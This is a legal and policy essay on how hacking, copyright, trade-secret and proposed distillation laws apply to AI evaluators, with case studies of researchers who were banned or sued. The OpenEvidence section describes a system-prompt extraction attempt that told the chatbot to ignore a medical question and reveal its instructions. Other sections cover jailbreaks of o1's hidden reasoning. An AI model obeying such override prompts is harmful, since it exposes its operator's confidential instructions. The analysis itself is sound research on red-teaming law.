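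To win under the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a company must show that it owned a trade secret connected with interstate or foreign commerce and that the defendant misappropriated it. Information qualifies only if the owner took reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. Misappropriation includes acquiring the secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone used improper means to get it.

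Improper means include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage and breach of a duty to maintain secrecy. The statute expressly excludes reverse engineering and independent derivation. A rival may buy a soft drink and analyze it in a laboratory, for example, but may not bribe an employee for the recipe.

A model's ordinary replies are hard to call secret when any paying customer can obtain them, so an evaluator who measures how often a model refuses questions faces little risk of a trade secret claim. The weights are clearly secret, and a hidden system prompt or raw chain of thought can be. Carlini and colleagues recovered part of an OpenAI model's weights, which is a harder case because they used reverse engineering but obtained something the company kept secret. OpenAI had approved the work in advance, so the team never had to test the question in court.

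Providers' contracts forbid reverse engineering, and the DTSA does not state whether breaching such a ban makes this otherwise lawful method improper. The researcher's best argument is that a promise not to analyze a product differs from a promise to keep a secret. A federal court in California accepted something close to this in *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), holding under the state's similar statute that reverse engineering software in breach of a license was not by itself an improper means. The software company could still sue for breach of contract.

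Copying in large quantities can weaken this defense. In *Compulife v. Newman*, a company offered free life insurance quotes on its website, and a hacker working for its competitors used a bot to collect more than 43 million of them. Although anyone could look up a single quote, the Eleventh Circuit said in 2020 that copying so many could be improper, and in 2024 it upheld a finding of liability. A provider accusing someone of distillation would surely cite that case. An article from IIPLA, an intellectual property association, argues that the comparison would be weak, because the quotes came from a proprietary database and the case also involved copied software. The article concludes that a trade secret claim over mass distillation is unlikely to succeed, and that the claim is strongest where a distiller uses fraudulent accounts or jailbreaks to reach hidden information.

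An evaluator who sends 9,600 questions sends far fewer than 43 million, but nobody knows where between those numbers a court would see a problem, or whether it would count questions at all.

### OpenEvidence v. Pathway Medical

In February 2025 OpenEvidence asked a federal court in Massachusetts to treat prompting its medical chatbot as trade secret theft. The chatbot was free and unlimited for health professionals, and the public could ask a weaker version two questions a week. Pathway Medical, based in Montreal, offered a competing product.

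OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 using the identification number of a health professional in Florida. It also alleges that on November 9 he entered dozens of prompts to try to extract the chatbot's system prompt, some disguised as medical questions. In one, he asked about the side effects of Dilantin, an epilepsy drug, and then told the chatbot to ignore that and reveal its instructions. Another prompt was "Haha pwned!!", a phrase familiar from published examples of such attacks.

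OpenEvidence sent Pathway a letter on December 19 demanding that it stop. OpenEvidence claimed that Pathway tried to get in again afterwards, and that investigating and blocking the accounts cost well over $5,000. It sued under the DTSA, the CFAA and section 1201, and for breach of contract and unfair competition.

OpenEvidence accepted benchmarking, in which a company compares a competitor's model with its own, as a normal practice, like tasting another company's soda. It argued that benchmarking should examine a model's ordinary outputs, and compared tricking the model into revealing its instructions to sneaking into a factory for the recipe. Few safety evaluators would object to that distinction when measuring refusal rates, but it would treat testing for system prompt leaks as improper, even though such leaks are a recognized security flaw.

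Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. It pointed out that OpenEvidence alleged only attempts, and claimed that the chatbot had answered with variations on "This question is outside the scope of OpenEvidence". Pathway argued that Mullie could not have misappropriated a secret he never obtained. That is a strong objection to a claim for damages over a completed theft, but OpenEvidence had also pleaded threatened misappropriation, which a court can issue an order to prevent. Pathway added that OpenEvidence never identified what was special about its system prompt, and that Anthropic publishes its own.

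Pathway's defense under the CFAA was less convincing in places. It called the chatbot a public website like LinkedIn, but the unlimited version required registration as a health professional. Pathway replied that Mullie was a doctor licensed in Canada, where doctors have no American identification number, and that he had used his real name. It also argued that blocking a competitor's accounts was not the kind of loss the statute covers. *Van Buren* gives this argument some support, since the Supreme Court described losses as technological harms such as corrupted files. *Power Ventures* weakens the argument because the court in that case counted staff time as a loss.

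No judge decided between them. Another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway in August 2025, and OpenEvidence withdrew its suit on October 23. It withdrew without prejudice, so it could bring the claims again, and it planned to pursue them in its separate case against Doximity, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025). In November, Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reported that a third suit, against Veracity Health, had settled.

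The Doximity case went further. OpenEvidence similarly accused Doximity of using false medical credentials and prompts meant to extract confidential information, which Doximity denied. 何 (2026) reports in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* that OpenEvidence dropped its trade secret claim but kept its claims under the CFAA and for breach of contract. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed the claims on both sides to continue. Hughes (2026) confirms in *OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle* that the companies settled in October while still exchanging evidence.

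A ruling that a claim may continue means only that the alleged conduct, if it happened, could be illegal. Still, the ruling is probably a warning for testers who use false credentials, and the abandoned trade secret claim suggests that theft was harder to argue. The cost of defending such a suit also matters. OpenEvidence demanded Pathway's source code and internal messages, and the destruction of any product derived from OpenEvidence's secrets, based on what Pathway described as one 15-minute chat. A small evaluator might give up its research long before a judge could reject those demands.

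### Reverse engineering in the European Union

Under the European Union's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016, a researcher may lawfully acquire a trade secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product or object that is available to the public. She may do the same with a product or object lawfully in her possession if she has no legally valid duty to limit what she acquires.

The directive's proviso about duties appears to apply only to products in someone's possession, not to products available to the public. Germany's version of the law separates the two cases in this way, so a contractual ban may not make it unlawful to study something already on public sale. But the directive's preamble describes reverse engineering in either case as lawful "except when otherwise contractually agreed". A European researcher testing a commercial API could argue that the model is available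 to the public, so breaking a contractual ban on testing wouldn't violate trade secret law. The provider would cite the preamble, and might add that a service running on its own computers is neither a product nor an object.

The directive also protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This might cover an auditor who exposes a company's false safety claim, but it would not cover one who publishes a system prompt because it is interesting.

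### Two researchers

Suppose two researchers each want to measure how often a closed model helps with requests for dangerous chemicals. Both pay for API access under their own names and use some jailbreaks. The first finishes her test on her original account. The provider suspends the second researcher's account halfway through her test and emails her that she may no longer use its services. She opens another account with a different email address and finishes the test.

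| Law | First researcher: her own paid account | Second researcher: a new account after suspension |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Low risk: the provider still accepts her key | Substantial risk: the provider has withdrawn permission in writing |
| Section 1201 | Low risk: the Copyright Office does not regard jailbreak prompts as circumvention | Low risk: the Office takes the same view of new accounts |
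| Trade secrets | Low risk if she collects ordinary replies | Somewhat higher: a concealed identity could count as misrepresentation |

The first researcher has probably breached the provider's terms by jailbreaking its model, so she could lose her account or face a contract claim. Her position under the CFAA would be weaker if she had posed as an employee of an approved testing partner to get access. It would also be less certain if her jailbreaks had targeted the hidden chain of thought, which is more likely than a list of refusals to count as an off-limits area and as a trade secret.

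The second researcher asked the same questions for the same reason, but a provider could base a CFAA claim on the email alone. It would have to show a loss of $5,000, which could come from a few engineers spending several days tracing her new account. She might persuade federal prosecutors that she was doing good-faith security research, but that wouldn't stop the provider from suing. Having a colleague run the remaining questions from his own account would not make her much safer, because the court in *Power Ventures* warned that enlisting a third party does not excuse access after permission has ended.

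Her safest course is to appeal the suspension and wait for written permission to return. If the provider takes months to answer, or updates the model in the meantime, she may have to restart the measurement.

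## How US distillation policy defines a model extraction attack

The statutes on hacking, copyright and trade secrets do not mention training one model on another's answers. A U.S. House bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (H.R. 8283), would label some of that training a "model extraction attack" and let the government punish foreigners who carry it out. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, both Michigan Republicans, introduced it on April 15, 2026. It does not appear to have become law by early December, but a Senate bill has since copied most of its definition.

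### The parts of the definition

The bill defines a model extraction attack as the unauthorized extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another AI model. The person must also breach the rules on access in at least one of these ways:

- getting around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions, whether the controls are technical or contractual
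- using fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials
- violating terms that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to build or improve another model

The bill protects only closed models with American owners. Under the bill, training on the answers of an open model such as Llama is not an attack, and neither is copying a closed model owned by a French company.

The bill doesn't define "capabilities". An opening statement of Congress's views gives weights and architectures as examples, though ordinary distillation copies neither. Carlini and colleagues did recover part of a model's weights, but they were not trying to build another model, so their work would have fallen outside the definition even if OpenAI had not approved it. The bill is therefore better suited to cases of imitating a model than to cases of extracting part of one.

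The required purpose is broad. The other model can be any size and need not compete with the original, and the definition makes no exception for work that "improves" a model's safety. A team that collects jailbreaks against Claude to make an open model more resistant to them meets the purpose requirement, because it is trying to improve another AI model.

The clause on terms of service leaves much of the definition to the providers. Anthropic forbids customers to train any AI model on Claude's outputs without authorization, while OpenAI forbids only the training of substitutes for its own models. A foreign university that trains a tiny research model on Claude's answers could therefore commit an attack, but it probably wouldn't if it used GPT's answers. Providers can also change their terms whenever they like, and under H.R. 8283 any new training restriction would become part of the federal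 definition the day it took effect. In *Sandvig*, the judge refused to read hacking law in a way that let website owners decide what counts as a crime. H.R. 8283 gives providers similar power over who can face sanctions, though it does not make extraction a crime.

The House text also counts terms set by an "authorized provider", so a researcher who uses Claude through another company's cloud would have to check that company's terms as well.

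Contractual access controls could matter to suspended researchers under H.R. 8283. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban has plainly gotten around a contractual restriction on access, so the Copyright Office's view that this is not circumvention would be little help.

Under the bill, training is not an attack if it complies with the provider's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorization. The bill has no matching exclusion for evaluation, academic research or security testing. Evaluators might need one, even though measuring a model is not building another, because the bill lets officials infer why someone sent the queries.

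### Inferring purpose from traffic

Officials may infer purpose from the "totality of circumstances". The bill's examples are the volume, structure, pattern, coordination and timing of the queries, their concentration on specific capabilities, the coordinated use of several accounts, and a match with another model's development schedule.

Evaluators produce most of these signs too. A careful safety test can take tens of thousands of queries on one subject, and testers often start as soon as a new model comes out, when a rival laboratory may also start copying it. The bill doesn't tell officials to consider evidence of innocence, such as a published test plan, although the word "totality" allows them to.

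A single inference could also satisfy two parts of the definition. If officials conclude from the traffic that a customer was collecting training data, and the provider's terms forbid this, they might also conclude that the customer broke the terms. An evaluator who used real credentials and bypassed nothing could then meet the definition because of traffic patterns alone. Records of how the evaluator used the answers would be a good defense, but the bill does not require officials to ask for them.

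### Who can be an entity of concern

The bill's penalties apply to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. The term includes anyone located or headquartered in a country of concern, subsidiaries of companies based there, and anyone acting under such an organization's direction. The countries of concern are Russia, China (including Hong Kong and Macau), and any others that the government designates from a list of countries under US arms embargoes.

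The term "entity of concern" also includes any foreign person who conducts or attempts a model extraction attack on an American-owned closed model. A laboratory in Toronto or Paris can therefore become one solely because of how it used a model.

US persons are not entities of concern. An American university or company that copies Claude in breach of Anthropic's terms may lose its account or face a lawsuit, but the government could not use the bill to sanction it or put it on the public list.

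The House bill does not define "United States person". The Senate bill, the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (BLADE Act), defines the term to include citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under US law and anyone located in the United States. Under that definition, a Chinese doctoral student working in California is a US person, but a Canadian professor in Montreal usually is not. US sanctions rules generally use the same definition, so officials would probably apply it to the House bill too.

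### A public list, export controls and sanctions

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the government would have to determine which entities of concern had carried out attacks. It would then have to name recent attackers on a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", which could stay online for up to five years. The list could include individuals, so a foreign researcher might appear on it.

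A committee of federal agencies would also vote on whether to add attackers to the Entity List, a Commerce Department register. Suppliers need a license to send a listed organization items that US export rules cover, which for a university could include computer chips and laboratory equipment. Only attacks that happen after the government finishes its first assessment would trigger a vote, so the campaigns that companies disclosed in February 2026 would not.

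The president could go further and block an entity's property in the United States, which in practice would also stop Americans from doing business with it. An American who kept working with a sanctioned foreign group could face civil or criminal penalties, so the bill could disrupt joint research even though Americans cannot be entities of concern. Foreign resellers who knowingly sell accounts to get around geographic restrictions would face the same measures as those who copy the models.

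The Senate bill is harsher. It would require the Commerce Department to put attackers on the Entity List and the president to block their property, including for attacks in the first assessment. The president could waive these measures after certifying to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest.

Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the public list or creates a procedure for contesting it. Both forbid the government to reveal a provider's confidential information on the list without the provider's permission. This protects trade secrets and detection methods, but a company could accuse a foreign laboratory and keep the evidence from the public.

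Some of the bill's other requirements could help evaluators. The government would have to examine the strengths and weaknesses of methods for detecting extraction, consult academic experts and publish a guide to best practices. If officials asked providers how often their detectors flag honest testers, the public might learn error rates that companies have not released.

### A Canadian university's 200,000 queries

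Suppose researchers at a Canadian university want to measure how well Claude can find and exploit software flaws. Five of them open paid API accounts in their own names and send 200,000 queries in a month, enough to measure about twenty behaviors to within one percentage point. They don't use jailbreaks or extra accounts to get around limits.

In one version of the study, the group publishes only scores. In the other, it also trains a small model on some of the answers, without asking Anthropic for authorization, to learn whether hacking skill passes from one model to another.

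| Part of the bill | Scores only | Scores and a small trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with an American owner | Met | Met |
| Unauthorized extraction of capabilities | Probably not met: the group measures Claude's abilities but does not copy them | Probably met: the small model acquires some of Claude's skill |
| Purpose of building or improving another model | Not met, though officials could infer it from the traffic | Met |
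| Getting around access controls | Not met | Not met |
| False or unauthorized credentials | Not met | Not met |
| Violating a ban on training | Not met | Met: Anthropic forbids training any model without authorization |
| Exclusion for permitted training | Not needed | Not available |
| Entity of concern | No | Yes: a foreign person who conducted an attack |
| Possible consequences | None if officials understand the study | Public listing, an Entity List vote and sanctions |

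The group that publishes only scores has done nothing the bill forbids, but its traffic looks suspicious because it sent many queries on one dangerous ability from several coordinated accounts. The timing would look suspicious too if a Canadian company released a coding model the same month. The group's best evidence that it complied would be its published method and the absence of any model trained on the answers.

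The group that trains a small model meets the definition even if that model is useless outside the laboratory, because the bill has no threshold for size, harm or commercial value. Officials might never pursue such a case, but if their assessment identified the university as an attacker, the House bill would require them to put it on the public list. Under the Senate bill, they would also have to impose export restrictions and sanctions unless the president granted a waiver. The sponsors probably don't want this result, but it follows from the text.

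Small changes to the study would affect how the bill treats it. If the study used GPT instead of Claude, the training would probably be lawful, because OpenAI's ban covers only the training of substitutes and the small model is not one. If the University of Michigan did the same work with Claude, it would breach Anthropic's policy but would not be an entity of concern.

Jailbreaks would make the analysis less certain, because a provider could call a safeguard classifier a technical access control, though that is as much of a stretch here as under hacking law. Even if officials accepted that argument, jailbreaking alone would not make the scores-only study an attack, because the group would still not intend to use the results for another model.

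The group might also publish all 200,000 answers, and a Chinese laboratory might download them and train a model on them. The House definition requires the "querying" to breach an access rule, but the laboratory would not have queried Claude. The university sent the queries, but not to train a model. The bill could therefore miss a large transfer of Claude's abilities while covering the small experiment in Canada.

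### From a unanimous committee vote to the defense bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved H.R. 8283 on April 22, 2026, one week after its introduction. The *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026) records a vote of 43–0. The committee adopted one amendment, Huizenga's *Amendment to H.R. 8283* (2026), which transferred the State Department's duties under the bill to the Commerce Department and did not change the definition.

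In June, Huizenga tried to attach the bill to the defense bill that Congress passes nearly every year, which often carries unrelated measures. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) kept the same definition. But the defense bill went to the House floor under a structured rule, which limits the amendments members can offer. The House Republican Cloakroom's list of floor amendments, *H.R. 8800*, does not include the model theft text. Huizenga's only listed amendment concerns AUKUS, a security partnership with Australia and the United Kingdom.

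Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* that by mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill. Negotiators sometimes add other measures to the final text, so the model theft language could still return. The BLADE Act has made less progress. Two senators from each party introduced it on August 5, and its official Senate record shows no action since its referral to the Banking Committee.

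In mid-November, supporters, including Hansen (2026) in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, were still asking Congress to pass the House bill. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report recommending that the government "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction". The report also found that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models. H.R. 8283 would not let the government list or sanction those firms, because they are not foreign. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill not passed by then has to start again.

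### What the executive branch has already done

On April 23, the day after the committee vote, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued a memorandum called NSTM-4, signed by its director, Michael Kratsios. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* describes it as part of the American response to Chinese distillation. The memorandum sets out the government's view of the threat and does not need Congress to act. But it cannot create new penalties the way H.R. 8283 would, and it does not change a researcher's contract with a provider.

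A joint advisory from the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI may affect researchers sooner, because it tells providers how to respond. The agencies published the advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns in September 2026. They accept that distillation is "legitimate and useful" in research, but accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of using it maliciously. They estimate that these companies extracted billions of tokens through millions of exchanges, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

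The agencies advise providers to watch for new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage, and for usage that is unusually heavy for the subscription price. An evaluator who signs up to test a new model can easily reach the maximum right away. The advisory's list of advanced distillation tactics also includes ways to check whether a provider has degraded its answers. Auditors run much the same checks to find out whether an interface is serving the advertised model.

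The most worrying recommendation from an auditor's perspective is that providers "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation. This makes sense against a copier, who might notice a ban and switch accounts but train on bad answers without realizing it. But if a provider mistook an evaluator for a copier, the altered answers would spoil the audit, while an error message would do much less damage. Providers could reduce the harm by telling evaluators afterwards that their answers had been altered.

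The advisory also appears to contain a mistake. It states that DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until August 2025, and Anthropic didn't release Claude Sonnet 4.5 until that September. The agencies may have given the wrong end date or combined several campaigns.

Its list of models that Moonshot used also includes gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with published weights and a license that allows people to train on the model's outputs. Using it would not be an attack under H.R. 8283, because it is not closed. These problems are a reason to want published evidence before the government names anyone on a public list, but they do not disprove the main accusations, which fit what the companies had reported.

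### Defining a "distillation attack"

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bipartisan House bill from October 2026, would have NIST, the federal standards institute, write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks. NIST would first have to define such attacks and distinguish them from the ordinary sharing around open models, according to Johnson (2026) in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

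The bill from Pat Harrigan and George Whitesides defines an entity of concern more narrowly than Huizenga's does. The entity must be based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, act under the direction of a company based in one of those countries, or be individually designated by NIST's director. The Canadian university would not qualify merely because it trained a model. The standards would also be voluntary, so a poor definition would not lead directly to sanctions. It could still cause harm if providers used it to configure their detectors, or if Congress later copied it into a law with penalties.

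NIST would have to clear up the confusion between distillation and distillation attacks. Johnson describes a distillation attack as training one model on the outputs and reasoning of another, usually stronger one, which is also what Google does when it distills Gemini Flash from a larger Gemini model. Hansen makes the opposite mistake and defines distillation itself as a process that uses false accounts. A reader of either article could conclude that distillation and fraud are the same thing.

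Nathan Lambert objects to the phrase "distillation attack" because distillation itself is standard practice, and his objection applies to both articles. In his example, a laboratory trains a PDF tool on GPT's answers, then uses the tool to produce data for a new model. This example is also a problem for H.R. 8283, which covers extraction to "develop" another model but does not specify how many steps can separate the answers from the final model. If the laboratory planned the whole sequence, officials could plausibly call it an attack. They would have a much weaker case if somebody found the tool years later and used it to convert documents.

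The bill's definition of an attack does not require deception, since violating a training clause is enough. The Canadian researchers gave their real names and paid for their access, but they would still count as attackers under it. The word "attack" is reasonable for a company that runs thousands of accounts under false names. Such a company is deceiving its supplier, and calling this a breach of contract makes it sound like a billing dispute. Security teams also need to share information about it as they would about any other intrusion.

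### The case for a law, and how to narrow it

Supporters argue that existing remedies do little against a foreign laboratory. It can replace a closed account within hours, and an American company would struggle to enforce a contract judgment in China. Export restrictions and sanctions at least threaten something the laboratory needs. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation also lets China get around American chip export controls, because copying a model takes fewer chips than developing one from scratch. The argument has some merit, though the copying company still needs chips to train and run its model.

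The evidence on how much distillation helps is less clear. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that American models were once 12 to 18 months ahead of foreign ones and that distillation had helped cut the lead to between 4 and 6 months. Just Security compares this with a UK AI Security Institute estimate that the gap between closed and open models in hacking ability shrank from 6 to 10 months in 2025 to between 4 and 7 months in mid-2026. Harrigan put the American lead at 6 to 12 months in October. None of these figures separates distillation from other causes, such as better research in China, and Meserole represents the companies whose models are being copied.

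The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, wants both NSTM-4 and H.R. 8283 to go further. Its *AI Distillation Attacks* recommends considering the Entity List and the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which allows sanctions on foreigners for serious trade secret theft. To use the 2022 law, the government would have to show that a model's answers, or whatever the copier learned from them, were trade secrets. That is hard to argue when any customer can buy the answers. H.R. 8283 avoids this problem by defining the offense separately, which is probably the best reason to pass a new law.

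The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, supports passing an amended version of the bill. Maldonado, in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, objects that terms of service are private contracts that vary between companies, change often and forbid much harmless conduct. She would limit the definition to intentional account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also wants the government to publish a summary of the evidence for each listing and Congress to write safe harbors for open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing.

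H.R. 8283 creates no crime of extraction, and it covers benchmarking only when someone also means to build or improve a model. In another article, the Center for Data Innovation warns that a badly drafted law could "inadvertently criminalize standard academic benchmarking", which overstates the danger from this bill. A foreign evaluator could still end up on the list if officials inferred the wrong purpose, and publishing a summary of the evidence would let the evaluator rebut it.

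Maldonado's narrower definition would work better than the current one in most of the cases described here. It would still cover networks of fake accounts, and it would exclude the Canadian university even if the university trained a model. It would also exclude a foreign company that distilled Claude on a huge scale under its own name. But Anthropic could stop that company by closing its account and refusing to open another, which it cannot do when it doesn't know who the customer is.

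Her definition would still need a research exemption. An auditor might register under an invented name so that the provider can't give the test special treatment, and then send 200,000 queries. Officials who looked only at the account and the traffic would see both fraud and systematic extraction. Congress could add evaluation and security testing to the bill's existing exclusion for permitted training, and require auditors to keep records showing what happened to the answers.

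## Researchers who were banned, warned or threatened

Providers have mostly responded to unwelcome probing by closing accounts. OpenAI has also threatened users with bans and accused a newspaper of hacking, but no provider appears to have sued a good-faith evaluator of a language model. Most cases with a named researcher date from 2023 and 2024. The two clearest cases involve Midjourney, which makes images.

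### Reid Southen's film stills

Reid Southen is a concept artist who has worked on films such as *The Matrix Resurrections*. In December 2023 Midjourney released a test version of its sixth model, and he saw an image from it that almost exactly matched a frame of the 2019 film *Joker*. He opened an account to find out what else the model would copy, and posted the results on X. Midjourney banned him within 12 hours, according to his account in *Disney's Big AI Lawsuit Includes Some Very Damning Images* (Plunkett, 2025). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, wrote the next day that Midjourney had also deleted Southen's history.

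Marcus and Southen then worked together and in two weeks found hundreds of recognizable characters from films and games, some in response to prompts that named no film or character. According to their article, *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* (2024), Southen needed new accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney closed those too without refunding his subscriptions. The article is ambiguous about the number of bans, but both Southen and IEEE Spectrum's summary of the article give three.

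Southen says Midjourney never told him which rule he had broken. After the first ban, the company added a sentence to its terms that forbids using the service to "try to violate the intellectual property rights of others" and in which it threatens legal action or a permanent ban. That rule can't have been the reason for the first ban. It also fits his work badly, since he was trying to show that the model made copies, not to profit from them.

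Some later accounts made the threat sound more personal. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), a memorandum to the Copyright Office by the Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers, supporters of a research exemption said Midjourney had changed its terms to warn infringers that "we're going to come find You". Marcus and Southen quote a different sentence as the one Midjourney added, and the "come find You" wording seems to be older. Neither sentence mentions Southen.

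The bans are well documented. Marcus described the first one almost immediately, The Decoder also reported it in *Midjourney will find you and collect that money*, and Midjourney does not appear to have disputed it. The motive is less certain. Marcus and Southen write only that the company "apparently sought to suppress our findings".

If that was the aim, it failed. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* records that Disney and Universal sued Midjourney for copyright infringement on June 11, 2025, and Plunkett found that images from Southen and his collaborator featured prominently in the case. Southen had hoped the studios would notice his work. He was collecting evidence against Midjourney rather than helping it fix a flaw, which makes the company's hostility easier to understand. But people with a grievance often look hardest for faults, and a rule that protected only friendly testers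 would not protect them.

### Tim Boucher's unfinished test

A few weeks after Southen's first ban, Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, an artist and online safety researcher in Canada. He had been making pictures for a book when an innocuous prompt produced nudity, which Midjourney's rules forbid. He could repeat the result, and worried that someone could combine the flaw with uploaded photographs to make fake nudes of real people. Boucher later wrote in *On the Need for DMCA Exemptions for AI Red Teaming*, a statement for the Copyright Office, that Midjourney had no bug bounty or private channel for such reports, so he published what he had found.

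Two weeks later a journalist reproduced the flaw and wrote about it. The Daily Dot dates the article to February 1, 2024, and Boucher says he lost his account less than 24 hours later. Midjourney gave no reason. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney’s Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that its tests with Boucher had easily produced nude images, and that The Daily Dot could still produce them after the ban. Boucher asked for a refund, his old images and, under Canadian privacy law, the reason for the ban. Midjourney had not answered him when The Debrief published its article, and did not respond to the outlet either.

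Press coverage seems a more likely cause of Boucher's ban than his testing, because Midjourney took no action in the two weeks when only he had publicized the flaw. Midjourney could still say that he broke its rules. It acknowledges in its guidelines that harmless prompts sometimes produce forbidden images and asks users to delete them, but Boucher went looking for more and published them.

Boucher then wanted to check whether Midjourney had fixed the problem, but he stopped because he believed that opening a second account might violate section 1201, the US law against breaking digital locks. He added that he would not have published his findings if he had known about that law. Given the Copyright Office's later view of new accounts, hacking law was probably a more realistic risk than section 1201.

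Southen had faced the same choice and opened new accounts. The two men's different reactions show why the number of bans is a poor measure of how much research the bans prevent. Boucher's statement is unusually direct evidence that fear of the law ended a test, although he wrote it with the Hacking Policy Council, which was campaigning for the exemption.

Midjourney had also banned Justin T. Brown, a video editor and satirist, in 2023. He had used it to make fake photographs of politicians cheating on their spouses, as a warning about what the technology could do, according to PetaPixel's *Artist Banned by Midjourney Over Fake ‘Photos’ of Cheating Politicians* (2023). That ban is easier to defend, because Brown could have made his point without realistic fakes of real people, which spread the harm he was warning about.

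### Warnings about o1's reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI began sending warnings to people who tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of its new o1 models. Benj Edwards reported this in Ars Technica, and eDiscovery Today's *OpenAI Has Threatened to Ban Users Who Probe ChatGPT o1* (2024) summarizes his article. One email, quoted by Landymore, in *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning*, said that further violations "may result in loss of access to GPT-4o with Reasoning". ("Strawberry" was the model's code name.)

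The best-known recipient was Marco Figueroa, who managed generative AI bug bounties at Mozilla. He posted that the email arrived after he tried several jailbreaks, and complained that it hindered safety research. Other users said they had received warnings merely for mentioning the model's reasoning. Figueroa's account is more useful as evidence because he said what he had been doing and had a professional reason to do it.

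In its emails, OpenAI accused users of trying to circumvent safeguards. This stretched the rule, because one of OpenAI's stated reasons for hiding the reasoning was competitive advantage. A user who got past the restriction might have learned a commercial secret but nothing dangerous. OpenAI's newer rule on "protected reasoning" at least makes clear to researchers what the company objects to.

OpenAI threatened bans, but the reports don't identify anyone who lost access for asking about o1's reasoning. A researcher could still reasonably have stopped asking because of the threat alone. Figueroa, for example, needed OpenAI's models for his job, and the email didn't say how many more attempts he could make.

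### The New York Times and "hacking"

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles to train models. As evidence, it showed that GPT-4 could reproduce passages almost word for word, sometimes after a prompt containing only the first few words of an article. In a court filing on February 26, 2024, OpenAI replied that the Times had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products". OpenAI said the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get these results, exploited a bug and used deceptive prompts that broke the terms of use. A lawyer for the Times answered that the newspaper had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying.

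OpenAI's accusation that the Times's research was hacking appears in a public filing, so nobody disputes that OpenAI made it, but it mattered less legally than many researchers feared. OpenAI did not sue the Times for hacking. It asked the court to dismiss only some of the newspaper's claims, and its legal arguments concerned other matters, such as how old some of the alleged copying was. A blog post about *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* is therefore wrong to say that OpenAI tried to have the lawsuit dismissed on the ground that the research was hacking. In April 2025 the judge let most of the case go ahead.

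In its *2024 Section 1201 Registers Recommendation*, the Copyright Office calls the filing's allegations "vague" and finds no clear link between them and the law on digital locks.

The Times was a plaintiff gathering evidence, so it isn't a typical evaluator. But academics use similar methods to measure how much training text a model has memorized, and they too may need many attempts. Researchers who read OpenAI's filing would have seen that the company was willing to call such work hacking in court.

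### A letter removed at Microsoft

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tested image models in his own time. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which Microsoft used in its own products. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. When he got no answer, he published an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model until it had fixed the problem.

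Jones says his manager told him that Microsoft's legal department demanded he delete the letter and would explain why by email. He deleted it but says he never received the explanation. He described these events in a letter to members of Congress and Washington State's attorney general in January 2024. In March he wrote to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board about violent and sexual images generated by Microsoft's Copilot Designer. After CNBC reported on his March complaint, Microsoft blocked several of the prompts he had criticized.

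Microsoft and OpenAI both disputed the original flaw, saying that Jones's technique did not bypass their safety systems. The evidence for the demand to delete the letter is mainly his own testimony. His case also differs from the others because Microsoft employed him, so he could have lost his job for ignoring its legal department, rather than just an account, as an outside tester might for ignoring a provider.

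### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

Facebook had treated outside researchers similarly before chatbots were common. Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy of New York University ran the Ad Observatory, a study of political advertising on the platform. Thousands of volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and sent them to the researchers. In October 2020 Facebook demanded that the researchers stop because its terms forbade automated collection. They continued, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their personal accounts and cut off their access to its research tools.

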